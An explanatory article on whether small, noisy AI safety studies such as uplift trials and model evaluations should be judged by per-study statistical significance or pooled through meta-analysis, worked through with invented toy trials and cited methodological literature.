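# Pooling Evidence or Requiring Statistical Significance in Small AI Safety Studies

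## What counts as a small, noisy safety study, and what are the two ways to read one?

Many of the studies behind decisions about AI safety are small. A research group may recruit a few dozen volunteers, or put a few dozen questions to a model, and get a result that chance could easily have changed. There are two common ways to read such a result. One is to count it only if it passes a test of statistical significance. The other, called pooling, is to combine it with the results of other studies on the same question, whether or not it is significant.

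Suppose people who used an AI system in a trial did somewhat better at a task than people who did not, with a p-value of 0.15. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the AI system made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05. One reader reports no significant effect, and another reports weak evidence of an effect. For a single trial, the difference is mostly one of wording. It matters more if two further trials also favour the AI users, with p-values of 0.20 and 0.12, because the first reader then counts three non-significant studies while the second sees the evidence of an effect getting stronger.

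### Trials with people and tests on models

An uplift trial randomly gives some people access to an AI system and compares their performance with that of people without it. In safety work, the task is often a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, such as growing a benign organism instead of a pathogen. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies in fields from biosecurity to education. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

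Published studies of harmful tasks are near the bottom of that range. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) tabulates nine of them. Three had 8, 10 and 25 people per condition, one had four to six teams per condition, and one had 62 company volunteers who all worked under both conditions. The developers had not published sample sizes for the other four.

The other kind of study has no human participants. Researchers give the model a set of questions or tasks and score its output to learn, for instance, whether it can correct a faulty laboratory protocol or whether it will deceive a user.

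The most obvious reason uplift trials stay small is that they are expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that somebody has to watch the participants while they work in a laboratory, both to collect data and to keep them safe. The ethics review, experiment and analysis can take weeks to months. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study of legal work had to use law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Hazardous information further limits who can take part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, warns that an organisation may end up recruiting only its own employees or people with a security clearance. Developers also release models on tight commercial schedules, and Vaccaro and colleagues observe that models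 advance from week to week while a large study with people takes months. A team that wants to repeat its trial on the next model has to recruit a new group of participants.

Tests on models are much cheaper to repeat, but good questions are scarce. Experts have to write the hard tasks, and once models answer most of a test correctly, only the few hardest items distinguish between them. If a model solves half of 30 tasks, the choice of tasks alone makes its score uncertain by about 9 percentage points in either direction. Rare behaviour is even harder to measure. If a model does something dangerous once in 200 attempts, a tester who runs 50 prompts has a 78% chance of never seeing it.

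Noise is a separate problem from size, but it matters most in small studies. People differ in how much they know and in how well they use AI. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues remarked that a complete novice may get little help from a chatbot that would help the same person a good deal after six months of practice. In a shared laboratory, one participant can contaminate a workstation and spoil the next participant's samples. The model's answers vary too, because the software usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Where answers need judgement, graders disagree. For these reasons, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish the number of test items, the number of repeat runs, a measure of uncertainty and the level of agreement between human graders. Repeat runs can't substitute for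 more test items. Running 30 questions a hundred times averages out the model's randomness, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 questions.

### The statistical terms, in one invented trial

Suppose five trials each compare 50 people who have an AI system with 50 who do not. Ten people succeed in each group without AI, while 12, 13, 15, 17 and 18 succeed in the groups with AI. The middle trial, where 15 people succeed with AI and 10 without, is enough to explain the terms.

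The effect size is how much difference the AI makes. In this trial the success rate is 20% without AI and 30% with it, so the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide performance with AI by performance without it, which gives 1.5 here.

The standard error is how much that estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the trial with new people. For two groups of 50, it is √(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.3 × 0.7/50), or about 8.6 points. People call a study noisy when its standard error is nearly as large as the effect, as it is here.

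The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, nearly always that the AI makes no difference. The estimate of 10 points is 1.16 standard errors from zero. If the null hypothesis were true, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time, so p is about 0.25. This is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, call that interpretation a misreading because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true. They add that a p-value depends on every other assumption too, including that nobody picked this analysis because of its result.

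A 95% confidence interval runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −7 to +27 points. Over many repetitions, 95% of ranges computed this way contain the true value. This one includes zero, so the trial is compatible with an AI that does nothing, but also with one that more than doubles the success rate. The trial found no significant effect, which readers can easily misread as no effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students and professionals interpret statistics. In research on Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean no effect when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

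The significance threshold is the p-value below which researchers declare a result significant, and they are supposed to fix it before they see the data. A false positive is a significant result when there is no real effect. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens in 5% of trials of a useless AI. A false negative is a non-significant result when the effect is real. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when there is a real effect of a stated size. If AI raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, a trial with 50 people per group has a power of about 21%, so it will miss the effect roughly four times in five. If 10 people succeed in the group without AI, the AI group would need at least 19 successes for a significant result, and none of the five invented trials reaches that number.

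So whether a study is small depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. Detecting the rise from 20% to 30% with 80% power takes nearly 300 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for the smallest effect of safety concern, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. If 10% of people succeed unaided, a fivefold improvement means 50%, and about 30 people per group would give 95% power. A trial of that size could be large enough to rule out a dramatic change but far too small to detect a modest one.

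The same dependence on size makes p-values hard to compare between studies. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, two trials have the same observed difference of 3 units, but the standard error is 2 in the first and 1 in the second, so their p-values are 0.13 and 0.003. A reader who looks only at significance would think the trials conflict, even though their estimates of the effect are identical.

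The last two terms come from Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to the effect itself. A prior is what a reader believes about the effect before seeing the trial, and a posterior is what the reader should believe afterwards. For example, a reader might start out thinking that AI is as likely to hurt as to help, and be about 95% sure that the effect is within 20 points of zero. After the trial with 15 successes against 10, this reader's best guess moves from zero to about 6 points, and the probability that AI helps rises from 50% to 81%. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability given the model and the prior, is −7 to +19 points. For a more sceptical reader, who was 95% sure that the effect was within 6 points of zero, the probability that AI helps rises only from 50% to 65%. Both readers learn something from a trial with p = 0.25,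 but how much they learn depends on the prior, which somebody has to choose and defend.

### What each reading has going for it

The disagreement predates AI by decades. Ronald Fisher, who popularized the p-value, used it to measure the evidence against the null hypothesis in the case at hand. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule, fixed beforehand, that would keep errors rare over many uses. Modern significance testing combines the two approaches, and Lytsy and colleagues blame this for the widespread misconception that a p-value gives the chance of being wrong.

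The case for the threshold reading comes from Neyman and Pearson. A threshold limits how often researchers raise a false alarm, and it commits them to a rule before they see the results. Without such a limit, an analyst who measures 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless AI has a 64% chance of finding at least one with p below 0.05, and can then write the paper about that one. AI evaluation offers many choices of this kind, from the wording of prompts to the scoring of answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends a much stricter threshold, p < 0.005, for new claims about the impact of AI, on the ground that the field is young and false positives set bad precedents. But a stricter threshold also makes small trials more likely to miss real effects. At 0.005, the invented trial's chance of detecting a real 10-point effect drops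 from 21% to about 5%.

The same guidelines advise against discarding the other results. They call for reporting exact p-values with effect sizes and confidence intervals, and for replacing "significant" and "non-significant" with graded labels such as "suggestive" and "strong". They combine a strict threshold for new claims with a view of evidence closer to Fisher's.

Under the pooling reading, every result counts in proportion to the information it carries. A trial with 200 people gets about twice the weight of a similar trial with 100, and a trial with p = 0.25 still moves the estimate a little. This is most appealing when studies are small, because most real effects of moderate size will then fall short of statistical significance, and even more so when missing an effect could do serious harm. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe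 is worse than a false alarm. They want lenient corrections for testing many outcomes, and they would not let a developer claim safety from a non-significant result without a further test showing that any effect lies within limits set in advance. Their main remedy, though, is larger studies rather than pooling. Paskov and colleagues come closer to the pooling view, concluding that policy should rest on converging evidence from several studies with complementary designs.

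Pooling also has weaknesses. An analyst can choose which studies to include after seeing their results. If all the trials used the same badly chosen task, pooling them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for the task. McCaslin and colleagues think small studies can be valuable but ask evaluators not to overstate them. A pooled figure is easy to overstate because it looks much more exact than the individual results behind it.

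People who add up evidence often speak of its "weight", which in statistics means the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The weights of independent studies add up. Regulators use the phrase "weight of evidence" for a structured judgement over several kinds of evidence, which may not involve this calculation.

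A reader can pool studies and still require statistical significance. A pooled estimate has its own p-value, which the reader can hold to any cut-off fixed in advance, however strict. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies, each with p = 0.10. None is significant at 0.05, but Fisher's formula combines them into an overall p-value of 0.01, which passes that threshold and fails one of 0.005. The dispute is over whether each study must be significant on its own before it counts. Someone who requires that, and then judges the research by how many studies were significant (a practice known as vote counting), would score these five studies zero out of five.

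## What happens when every study must be significant on its own?

None of the five invented trials from the previous section (the "toy trials") is statistically significant on its own either. In each trial, 10 of the 50 people in the group without AI succeed.

| Trial | Successes with AI | Difference (points) | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 50 | 4 | −12 to +20 | 0.63 | No |
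| 2 | 13 of 50 | 6 | −10 to +22 | 0.47 | No |
| 3 | 15 of 50 | 10 | −7 to +27 | 0.25 | No |
| 4 | 17 of 50 | 14 | −3 to +31 | 0.11 | No |
| 5 | 18 of 50 | 16 | −1 to +33 | 0.07 | No |

(The p-values are two-sided and use the normal approximation, which treats the error in each estimate as following a bell curve.)

A reader who requires each trial to be significant on its own will count five failures to find an effect, even though all five differences favour the AI users and the pooled data have a p-value of about 0.01. If just one more AI user had succeeded in trial 5, that trial's p-value would have been 0.04, and the same reader would have called the evidence mixed.

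### Counting significant studies

Suppose the AI raises the success rate from 20% to 30%. Each trial then has about 21% power, so out of five trials there is a 30% chance that none is significant, a 41% chance that exactly one is, and a 7% chance that three or more are. A reader who goes with the majority will therefore miss the effect 93% of the time.

If the AI were useless, there would be a 77% chance that none of the five trials was significant. Someone who knew only that none was significant would therefore be right to lean towards no effect. But that count leaves out the measured differences, which here suggest an effect.

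When each trial has low power, adding trials makes the majority rule worse. With 15 trials of the same size and the same real effect, the chance that most of them are significant falls from 7% to 0.6%, and with 25 trials it is 0.07%. As trials accumulate, the share that are significant approaches the power of each trial, which is 21% here, so a rule that requires more than half of them to be significant, or even a third, becomes more likely to fail. The statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin described this problem in 1980. Viechtbauer (2016) summarises their work in a lecture on meta-analysis, saying that vote counting at low power fails to find a true effect as the number of studies grows without limit. With 80% power per trial, adding trials helps, and a majority of five would be significant 94% of the time. Vote counting works tolerably well when every study is large relative to the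 effect being tested, but combining studies is least necessary in that case.

Low power can also make a consistent body of research look contradictory. Del Re's *The Schmidt (1992) Case Study* recreates an example from the psychologist Frank Schmidt, in which 21 studies examine whether an employment test predicts job performance. Each study has 68 people and a true correlation of 0.22, but only about 30–40% of the studies come out significant. A reviewer who sorts them by significance would report inconsistent findings and might look for reasons the test works in some companies and fails in others, even though all the variation is chance. Schmidt (1996) blamed reliance on significance testing for slowing the growth of knowledge in psychology and hoped that researchers would eventually stop using it in individual studies.

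A textbook chapter titled *Why vote-counting is bad* describes three imaginary studies of ibuprofen for depression. All three find that it reduces symptoms by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, but only the largest study is significant. A reader who sees that study first and counts the other two as failures becomes less confident, even though their results agree with the first. In another of the chapter's examples, vote-counting errs in the other direction. Two tiny studies with 50 people between them find large, significant effects, and a third with 550 people finds almost no effect. The vote is two to one for an effect, although most of the people were in the study that found almost none.

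Medical reviewers have largely settled this argument. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, has a handbook on how to combine studies. In its chapter on what to do when effects can't be averaged, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting by statistical significance "unacceptable". Their main objection is that it counts an underpowered study as showing no benefit even when the study's results are compatible with an important one. They also warn that reviewers count votes this way without noticing, when they write that "most studies found" something or that 3 of 10 studies showed an improvement and don't say what rule they used.

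The handbook does allow reviewers to count directions of effect. Each study counts for or against the treatment according to which group did better, whatever its p-value or size. A sign test then calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each direction were equally likely. All five toy trials favour AI. If AI made no difference, the probability of all five pointing in the same direction would be 1 in 16, a two-sided p-value of 0.06.

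That is the smallest p-value this sign test can produce from five studies, so the result can't reach significance at 0.05. But the test gains power as studies accumulate. If the real effect is 10 points, each study has about an 88% chance of getting its direction right, and 25 such studies would give a significant result about 99% of the time.

Counting directions still wastes information, because 12 successes against 10 counts the same as 18 against 10. Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, agree with critics who call the conventional count by significance worthless. They would use better kinds of vote counting only for studies that don't report enough to calculate an effect size. The toy trials report enough, so vote counting is unnecessary here.

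### Why a significant result from a small trial is usually too large

Requiring significance also tends to exaggerate the effects in the studies that pass. With 50 people per group, a difference must exceed about 17 points to be significant. If the true effect is 10 points, every significant trial in the right direction overstates it by a factor of at least 1.7. On average, the significant trials would overstate it by a factor of about 2.2, so a reader who saw only those would conclude that AI adds about 22 points.

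An effect that reaches significance in a small, noisy trial isn't necessarily strong, and the noise makes the estimate of its size less trustworthy. Such a trial can reach significance only with a large estimate, and when the true effect is modest, a large estimate is most likely due to chance.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of this problem. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is how many times too large a significant estimate is on average. The wrong-sign rate, or Type S error, is the probability that a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. Both depend on the true effect, so the analyst has to assume a plausible size for it. They insist that this assumption should come from outside the study, such as a review of earlier research, because the study's own estimate may already be inflated. For one toy trial, the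 calculation gives these results:

| True effect (points) | Power | Average exaggeration if significant | Wrong direction if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 9.6 times | 24% |
| 5 | 9% | 4.0 times | 6% |
| 10 | 21% | 2.2 times | 0.4% |
| 20 | 61% | 1.3 times | under 0.01% |

This fits the pattern Gelman and Carlin describe, in which exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50% and wrong signs become a problem below about 10%. At 80% power, the average exaggeration is only a factor of 1.12.

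One published study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research had found that most influences on the sex ratio shift it by about one percentage point. If the true difference were a full point, a significant result from this study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about 8 times too large. At 0.3 points, the figures would be roughly 40% and 25 times. A sample of nearly 3,000 people is large for psychology, but it was much too small for an effect of that size.

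An inflated result also misleads whoever runs the next trial. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes how this happens in medicine. Researchers plan a confirmatory trial around the exaggerated effect, recruit too few patients, get a non-significant result and conclude that the original finding failed to replicate. The same could happen with the toy trials. Suppose a team saw 19 successes with AI against 10 without, assumed the 18-point difference was the true effect, and recruited the 96 people per group needed to detect it with 80% power. If the true effect were 10 points, the new trial would have only 36% power.

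Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated the statistical power of 23,747 randomised trials in Cochrane's database. They divided each trial's estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-value. Chance alone spreads z-values out by a known amount, so they removed that amount from the observed spread to estimate how large the true effects were compared with the noise. The median power against the true effect was 13% and the average was 28%. About 88% of the trials had less than 80% power. At the median power, a significant result would overstate the true effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average. If a reader knows only that a result was barely significant, the typical exaggeration is a factor of about 1.7.

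Van Zwet and colleagues point out that planners aim for high power to detect an effect that would matter to patients, and many treatments turn out to have smaller effects, so these figures do not mean that the planners miscalculated. Power in psychology is somewhat higher but still poor. Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos (2017), in *What Meta-Analyses Reveal about the Replicability of Psychological Research*, surveyed 200 areas of research and found a typical median power of about 36%, with only about 8% of studies reaching 80%. The nine trials of harmful tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulated are far too few for a similar calculation in AI safety.

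Lakens (2025) criticizes these measures in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, arguing that the wrong-sign rate adds nothing to the ordinary error rates of a directional test, and that there are clearer ways to teach people about inflated effects. Gelman replied that he still recommends such calculations for planning and evaluating studies, though he seldom needs them himself because he rarely selects results by significance.

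Lakens et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, prefer to report the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that would be significant. For the toy trial, this is the 17 points above. Calculating it doesn't require guessing the true effect, but without such a guess a reader can't tell how much a significant result exaggerates that effect. Both sides accept that selecting significant results inflates effect estimates.

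### The case for thresholds

Thresholds are still useful. Even if an AI system makes no difference, about half of all trials will favour the people who used it, so a reader who counts every result and applies no cut-off will often be misled. A pooled estimate would also favour those people about half the time. Somebody has to decide how large a difference is too large to put down to chance, preferably before seeing the results. Fixing the rule in advance also makes it possible for a claim to fail. Without one, a researcher who hoped for an effect can call a p-value of 0.04 proof, 0.15 promising and 0.40 a reason to do a bigger study.

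There is also good evidence that significant results usually have the correct sign. *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism* (van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek, 2026) analysed about 180,000 studies in 16 collections, from medicine and economics to ecology and education. After correcting for the tendency to publish significant results, it estimated that a significant result has the correct sign at least 96% of the time in every collection. In the Cochrane trials the figure is 97%, falling to about 90% for results that only just reach significance. This is the strongest empirical support for thresholds, and one of the paper's authors, Gelman, is among their best-known critics.

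The same analysis shows why failing the threshold is much less informative than passing it. An exact repeat of a barely significant study would be significant again only 30–44% of the time, depending on the collection, even though the original direction was probably right. Across all the Cochrane trials, significant or not, the observed direction is correct about 77% of the time. Since about 28% of those trials would be significant without selective publication, the figures imply that the non-significant ones point the right way about 69% of the time. Each non-significant trial is therefore weak evidence about the direction of an effect, and a reader who discards those trials loses that evidence.

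All of these percentages assume that nobody chose the analysis because of its result. Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek are optimistic only about research they have no strong reason to distrust, and their figure of roughly 90% for a new study with a z-value between 2 and 3 applies only if the study is preregistered and honestly analysed. Preregistering a study means publicly recording its main outcome and analysis before the data come in. An analyst who has promised to compare overall success rates can't switch to the one subtask where AI users did best. Preregistration also needs a threshold, because the planned analysis must have a criterion for success.

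However, significance thresholds also create some of the selection they are meant to guard against. When journals and readers reward significant results, researchers have a reason to leave other results unpublished or to keep analysing their data until they find something significant. In the clinical trial registries that van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek studied, non-significant results were about 56% as likely to appear as significant ones. The estimates were lower in the five other collections meant to represent whole fields, although van Zwet and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

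Defenders of thresholds disagree about where to put them. In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), Daniel Benjamin and many co-authors proposed a threshold of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and called results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". They argued that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence because such data are only about three times more probable if the effect is real than if there is none. The guidelines for AI evaluation described in the previous section recommend the same threshold. To keep 80% power, a study needs about 70% more participants at 0.005 than at 0.05. With the same sample, the stricter threshold prevents more false alarms, but the results that pass exaggerate the true effect more. In a toy trial with a true effect of 10 points, the observed difference would have to be about 24 points to pass, or 2.4 times the true effect.

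Daniël Lakens and his co-authors answered in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018) that no single threshold suits every study. They wanted researchers to choose a threshold before collecting data and defend it, taking into account how much harm each kind of error would do. The chosen threshold could be stricter or looser. With a threshold of 0.20, trials 4 and 5 in the toy example would have passed, and each trial's power to detect a 10-point effect would have risen to 46%. Because that is less than half, a majority vote would still become more likely to miss the effect as trials accumulated. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends testing whether the effect exceeds the smallest size that would matter, instead of whether it differs from zero. This makes a positive finding more meaningful but harder for a small trial to produce.

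### Which of these arguments apply to each study separately?

Most arguments for limiting false alarms don't require every study to be significant on its own. The limit can apply to one test of the combined data as well as to five separate tests. Counting significant trials controls errors badly. If a reader accepts an effect whenever at least one of five trials is significant, a useless AI will pass 23% of the time. If the reader requires at least three, it will pass about 0.1% of the time, but a real 10-point effect will pass only 7% of the time. A single test of all 500 people at the 0.05 threshold has a 5% false-alarm rate and 74% power to detect the same effect. The arguments for a stricter limit, a justified limit or a minimum effect also apply to the combined test.

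Pooled analyses can be preregistered too, if someone writes down which trials to combine, and how, before the results are known. But people often decide to pool studies after reading them. In that case, a trial that passes its own preregistered test has an advantage, because its result doesn't depend on a later choice of which trials to combine it with.

Each study needs to be statistically significant on its own in two situations. The first is when the claim is about that particular study, for example that this model helped these participants with this task. Results from other models and tasks may make the claim more plausible, but they can't show that the effect was present in this trial.

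The requirement also makes sense when a decision-maker wants two teams to confirm a finding independently, so that one team's mistake or misconduct can't produce the whole result. A pooled estimate doesn't protect against this, because a single botched trial with a huge difference can pull up the average. But both studies must be large enough that they are likely to reach significance if the effect is real. With a real effect of 10 points, two trials with nearly 300 people per group, and so 80% power each, would both be significant 64% of the time. Two toy trials would both be significant less than 5% of the time, so requiring independent confirmation from studies of that size would mean rejecting almost every real effect of 10 points.

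## How are the results of several small studies averaged, and what if there is only one?

Pooling usually means taking a weighted average of the estimated effects, a calculation that statisticians call a meta-analysis. More precise trials should count for more, so the usual weight is one divided by the square of the trial's standard error. If trial i has estimate yᵢ and standard error sᵢ:

wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

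pooled effect = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ

standard error of the pooled effect = 1/√(Σwᵢ)

Halving a trial's standard error therefore quadruples its weight. The toy trials are all the same size, so their weights are nearly equal.

| Trial | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8.28 | 0.0146 | 21% |
| 2 | 6 | 8.40 | 0.0142 | 21% |
| 3 | 10 | 8.60 | 0.0135 | 20% |
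| 4 | 14 | 8.77 | 0.0130 | 19% |
| 5 | 16 | 8.84 | 0.0128 | 19% |

The pooled difference is 9.8 points. The weights add up to 0.0681, so the standard error is 3.8 points, less than half that of any single trial. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 17 points, and p is about 0.01.

In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) advise against averaging differences in percentage points, because ratios tend to vary less from study to study. The choice hardly matters here, as the pooled odds of success are 1.7 times as high with AI (interval 1.1 to 2.6) and p is again 0.01. For small studies they also prefer Mantel-Haenszel weights, because a small study gives a poor estimate of its own standard error. Those weights would count the toy trials equally and give a pooled difference of 10.0 percentage points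 instead of 9.8.

A bigger concern is the assumption that all five trials measure one common effect and differ only by chance. Deeks and colleagues note that the average can be meaningful without this assumption. But the average then describes only these five trials and doesn't predict the result of a sixth.

### When the true effect varies between trials

Uplift trials may differ in the model, the task and the participants' experience, so the true effect probably differs too. Statisticians call such differences heterogeneity. The random-effects model allows for them by treating the true effects as scattered around an average μ, with a standard deviation of τ (tau):

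yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ, where uᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²) and eᵢ ~ Normal(0, sᵢ²)

Here uᵢ is how far the true effect in trial i is from the average, and eᵢ is the chance error in measuring it. If the average and tau were both 10 points, about 95% of true effects would lie between −10 and +30 points. In about one setting in six, the AI would make people worse at the task.

The formulas for the pooled effect and its standard error stay the same, but the weights become 1/(sᵢ² + τ²). A larger τ makes the weights more equal, because even a very large trial measures the effect in only one setting. A larger τ also widens the interval. Even with five trials of unlimited size, the standard error of the average would be τ/√5.

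Somebody has to supply a value for tau. The most familiar estimate comes from Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird, who published it in 1986. It compares the observed spread of the results with the spread that chance alone would produce:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − pooled effect)²

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ), or zero if this is negative

In these formulas, k is the number of trials and the weights are the original ones, 1/sᵢ². If the true effect were the same in every trial, Q would average k − 1, which is 4 for five trials. The toy trials have a Q of 1.42, so they agree slightly better than expected by chance. The estimated tau is therefore zero, and the random-effects answer is identical to the common-effect answer.

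That zero is weak evidence that the effect doesn't vary. Five trials of this size would produce an estimate of zero 59% of the time if tau were zero, but also 44% of the time if it were 5 points and 21% of the time if it were 10. A standard 95% confidence interval for tau runs from zero to about 12 points. The data are some evidence against the larger values, since the five results would agree this closely only about 4% of the time if tau were 10, but five noisy trials can't establish how much the effect varies. If the analyst assumes a tau of 5, the p-value for the pooled effect rises from 0.01 to 0.03. At a tau of 10, the p-value is 0.09 and the confidence interval for the pooled effect runs from −2 to 21 points. The result stops being significant at 0.05 when tau reaches about 7.

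The estimated variation between studies is also often zero when the true variation is large. In *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases*, Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016) simulated 10,000 meta-analyses modelled on three small studies of children with liver transplants. The true effects varied substantially, yet the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of that variation was zero in 52% of the meta-analyses. In a similar simulation with six studies, it was zero in 33%.

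For a decision about the next AI system, the average effect may matter less than the range of effects across settings. A prediction interval describes that range. If M is the pooled average and SE its standard error, a simple 95% version is:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and is 2.78 for five trials. The prediction interval for the toy trials runs from −22 to +42 points with a tau of 10, and from −1 to +20 with the estimated tau of zero. Deeks and colleagues warn that prediction intervals based on few studies can be much too wide or much too narrow, and encourage their use only with about five or more studies.

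### Corrections for having few trials

The ordinary confidence interval treats the estimate of tau as if it were the true value. Joachim Hartung and Guido Knapp, and independently Kurex Sidik and Jeffrey Jonkman, proposed a correction. It replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with the t-value, which is 2.78 for five trials, 4.30 for three and 12.71 for two. It also multiplies the standard error by √q, where q is the observed spread of the results divided by the spread the fitted model predicts.

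For the toy trials, q is 1.42/4, or 0.35, so the standard error shrinks by 40%, which more than offsets the larger t-value. The correction is meant to allow for more uncertainty, but here it narrows the interval from 2.3 to 17.3 points to 3.4 to 16.1 points. The usual remedy is to stop q from falling below 1. The interval then runs from −1 to 20 points, and p is 0.06.

*Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) gives a real example of this problem. Three studies examined whether a genetic variant was associated with juvenile arthritis. The estimated tau was zero and q was 0.31. The ordinary interval and the Hartung-Knapp interval without a floor both excluded zero, but the Hartung-Knapp interval with the floor included it. The conclusion depended on whether the floor was used, and it wasn't possible to tell from the data which version was appropriate.

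In *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses* (2019), ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average less than 90% of the time when there were five studies and the effect varied appreciably between them. Hartung-Knapp intervals came close to 95%. Röver and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of 2 to 11 studies and found that Hartung-Knapp intervals without a floor work well when the studies are equally precise, but contain the true average too rarely when some studies are much larger than others. Adding the floor largely fixes this but often makes the intervals too wide, especially with two studies. On average, the floor changed the interval in 61% of their simulated meta-analyses.

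The toy trials have nearly equal standard errors, so these simulations don't show that the interval without a floor is unreliable for them. The argument for the floor is that chance agreement among five results shouldn't count as extra precision. Cochrane's software suggests the Hartung-Knapp method only when there are more than two results and the estimated tau is above zero, so for the toy trials it would keep the ordinary interval of 2 to 17. Deeks and colleagues consider neither method satisfactory for two or three studies and advise reviewers to compare both. *Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) describes further corrections, including one that builds the interval by simulation.

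### Partial pooling

A hierarchical Bayesian model uses the same equations but doesn't fix tau at a single value. It also estimates the effect in each trial, using data from the other trials as well as that one. This is called partial pooling because it lies between analysing each trial alone and assuming they all have the same effect.

The analyst begins with a prior for the average effect and a prior for tau. For any particular value of tau, the best estimate for a trial is a mixture of its own result and the average, in which its own result gets this much weight:

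τ² / (τ² + sᵢ²)

The estimate for a trial therefore depends more on the other trials when its standard error is large. It also depends more on them when tau is small, because they are then a good guide to this one. The table shows how this changes the lowest and highest toy results, using a flat prior for the average, which favours no value over another.

| Tau (points) | Weight on a trial's own result | Trial 1 (observed 4) | Trial 5 (observed 16) | 95% interval for the average |
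|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.8 | 9.8 | 2 to 17 |
| 5 | about 25% | 8.3 | 11.3 | 1 to 19 |
| 10 | about 57% | 6.4 | 13.3 | −2 to 21 |
| 20 | about 84% | 4.9 | 15.0 | −9 to 29 |

The model then averages over all possible values of tau, weighting each by its prior probability and how well it fits the data. The final intervals therefore include the uncertainty about tau.

With few trials, the result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior for tau is half-normal (the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero) with a scale of 5 points, the 95% credible interval for the average effect in the toy example is about 2 to 18 points. With a scale of 10 it is about 1 to 19, and with a flat prior on tau it is about −1 to 21. The probability that AI helps on average is 99%, 98% and 97% respectively. A reader who uses that probability would reach much the same conclusion under all three priors,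 but one who checks whether the interval excludes zero would reach a different verdict under the flat prior.

The data provide some information about tau, but not much. Under the prior with a scale of 10, the median value of tau falls from 6.7 points before the data to about 3.5 afterwards. Two trials provide even less information. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) has an example with two studies in which the data barely changed the probability distribution of tau. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis of aggregate data on clinical events* (2025) compared the influence of the prior in a small and a large meta-analysis. Switching from an extremely wide prior on tau to a narrow one shortened the interval by 18.4% with 9 cancer trials, but by only 5.4% with 54 trials of a diabetes drug.

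Friede and colleagues included Bayesian intervals in their transplant simulations. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average and, in brackets, the intervals' mean width. Effects are log odds ratios, and the Hartung-Knapp row uses the floor.

| Method | Three studies | Six studies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 91.7% (2.51) | 93.1% (1.28) |
| Hartung-Knapp | 99.9% (5.58) | 98.0% (1.71) |
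| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 94.2% (2.38) | 95.5% (1.30) |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1 | 98.0% (3.00) | 97.8% (1.55) |
| Uniform prior from 0 to 4 | 100.0% (4.84) | 99.0% (1.91) |

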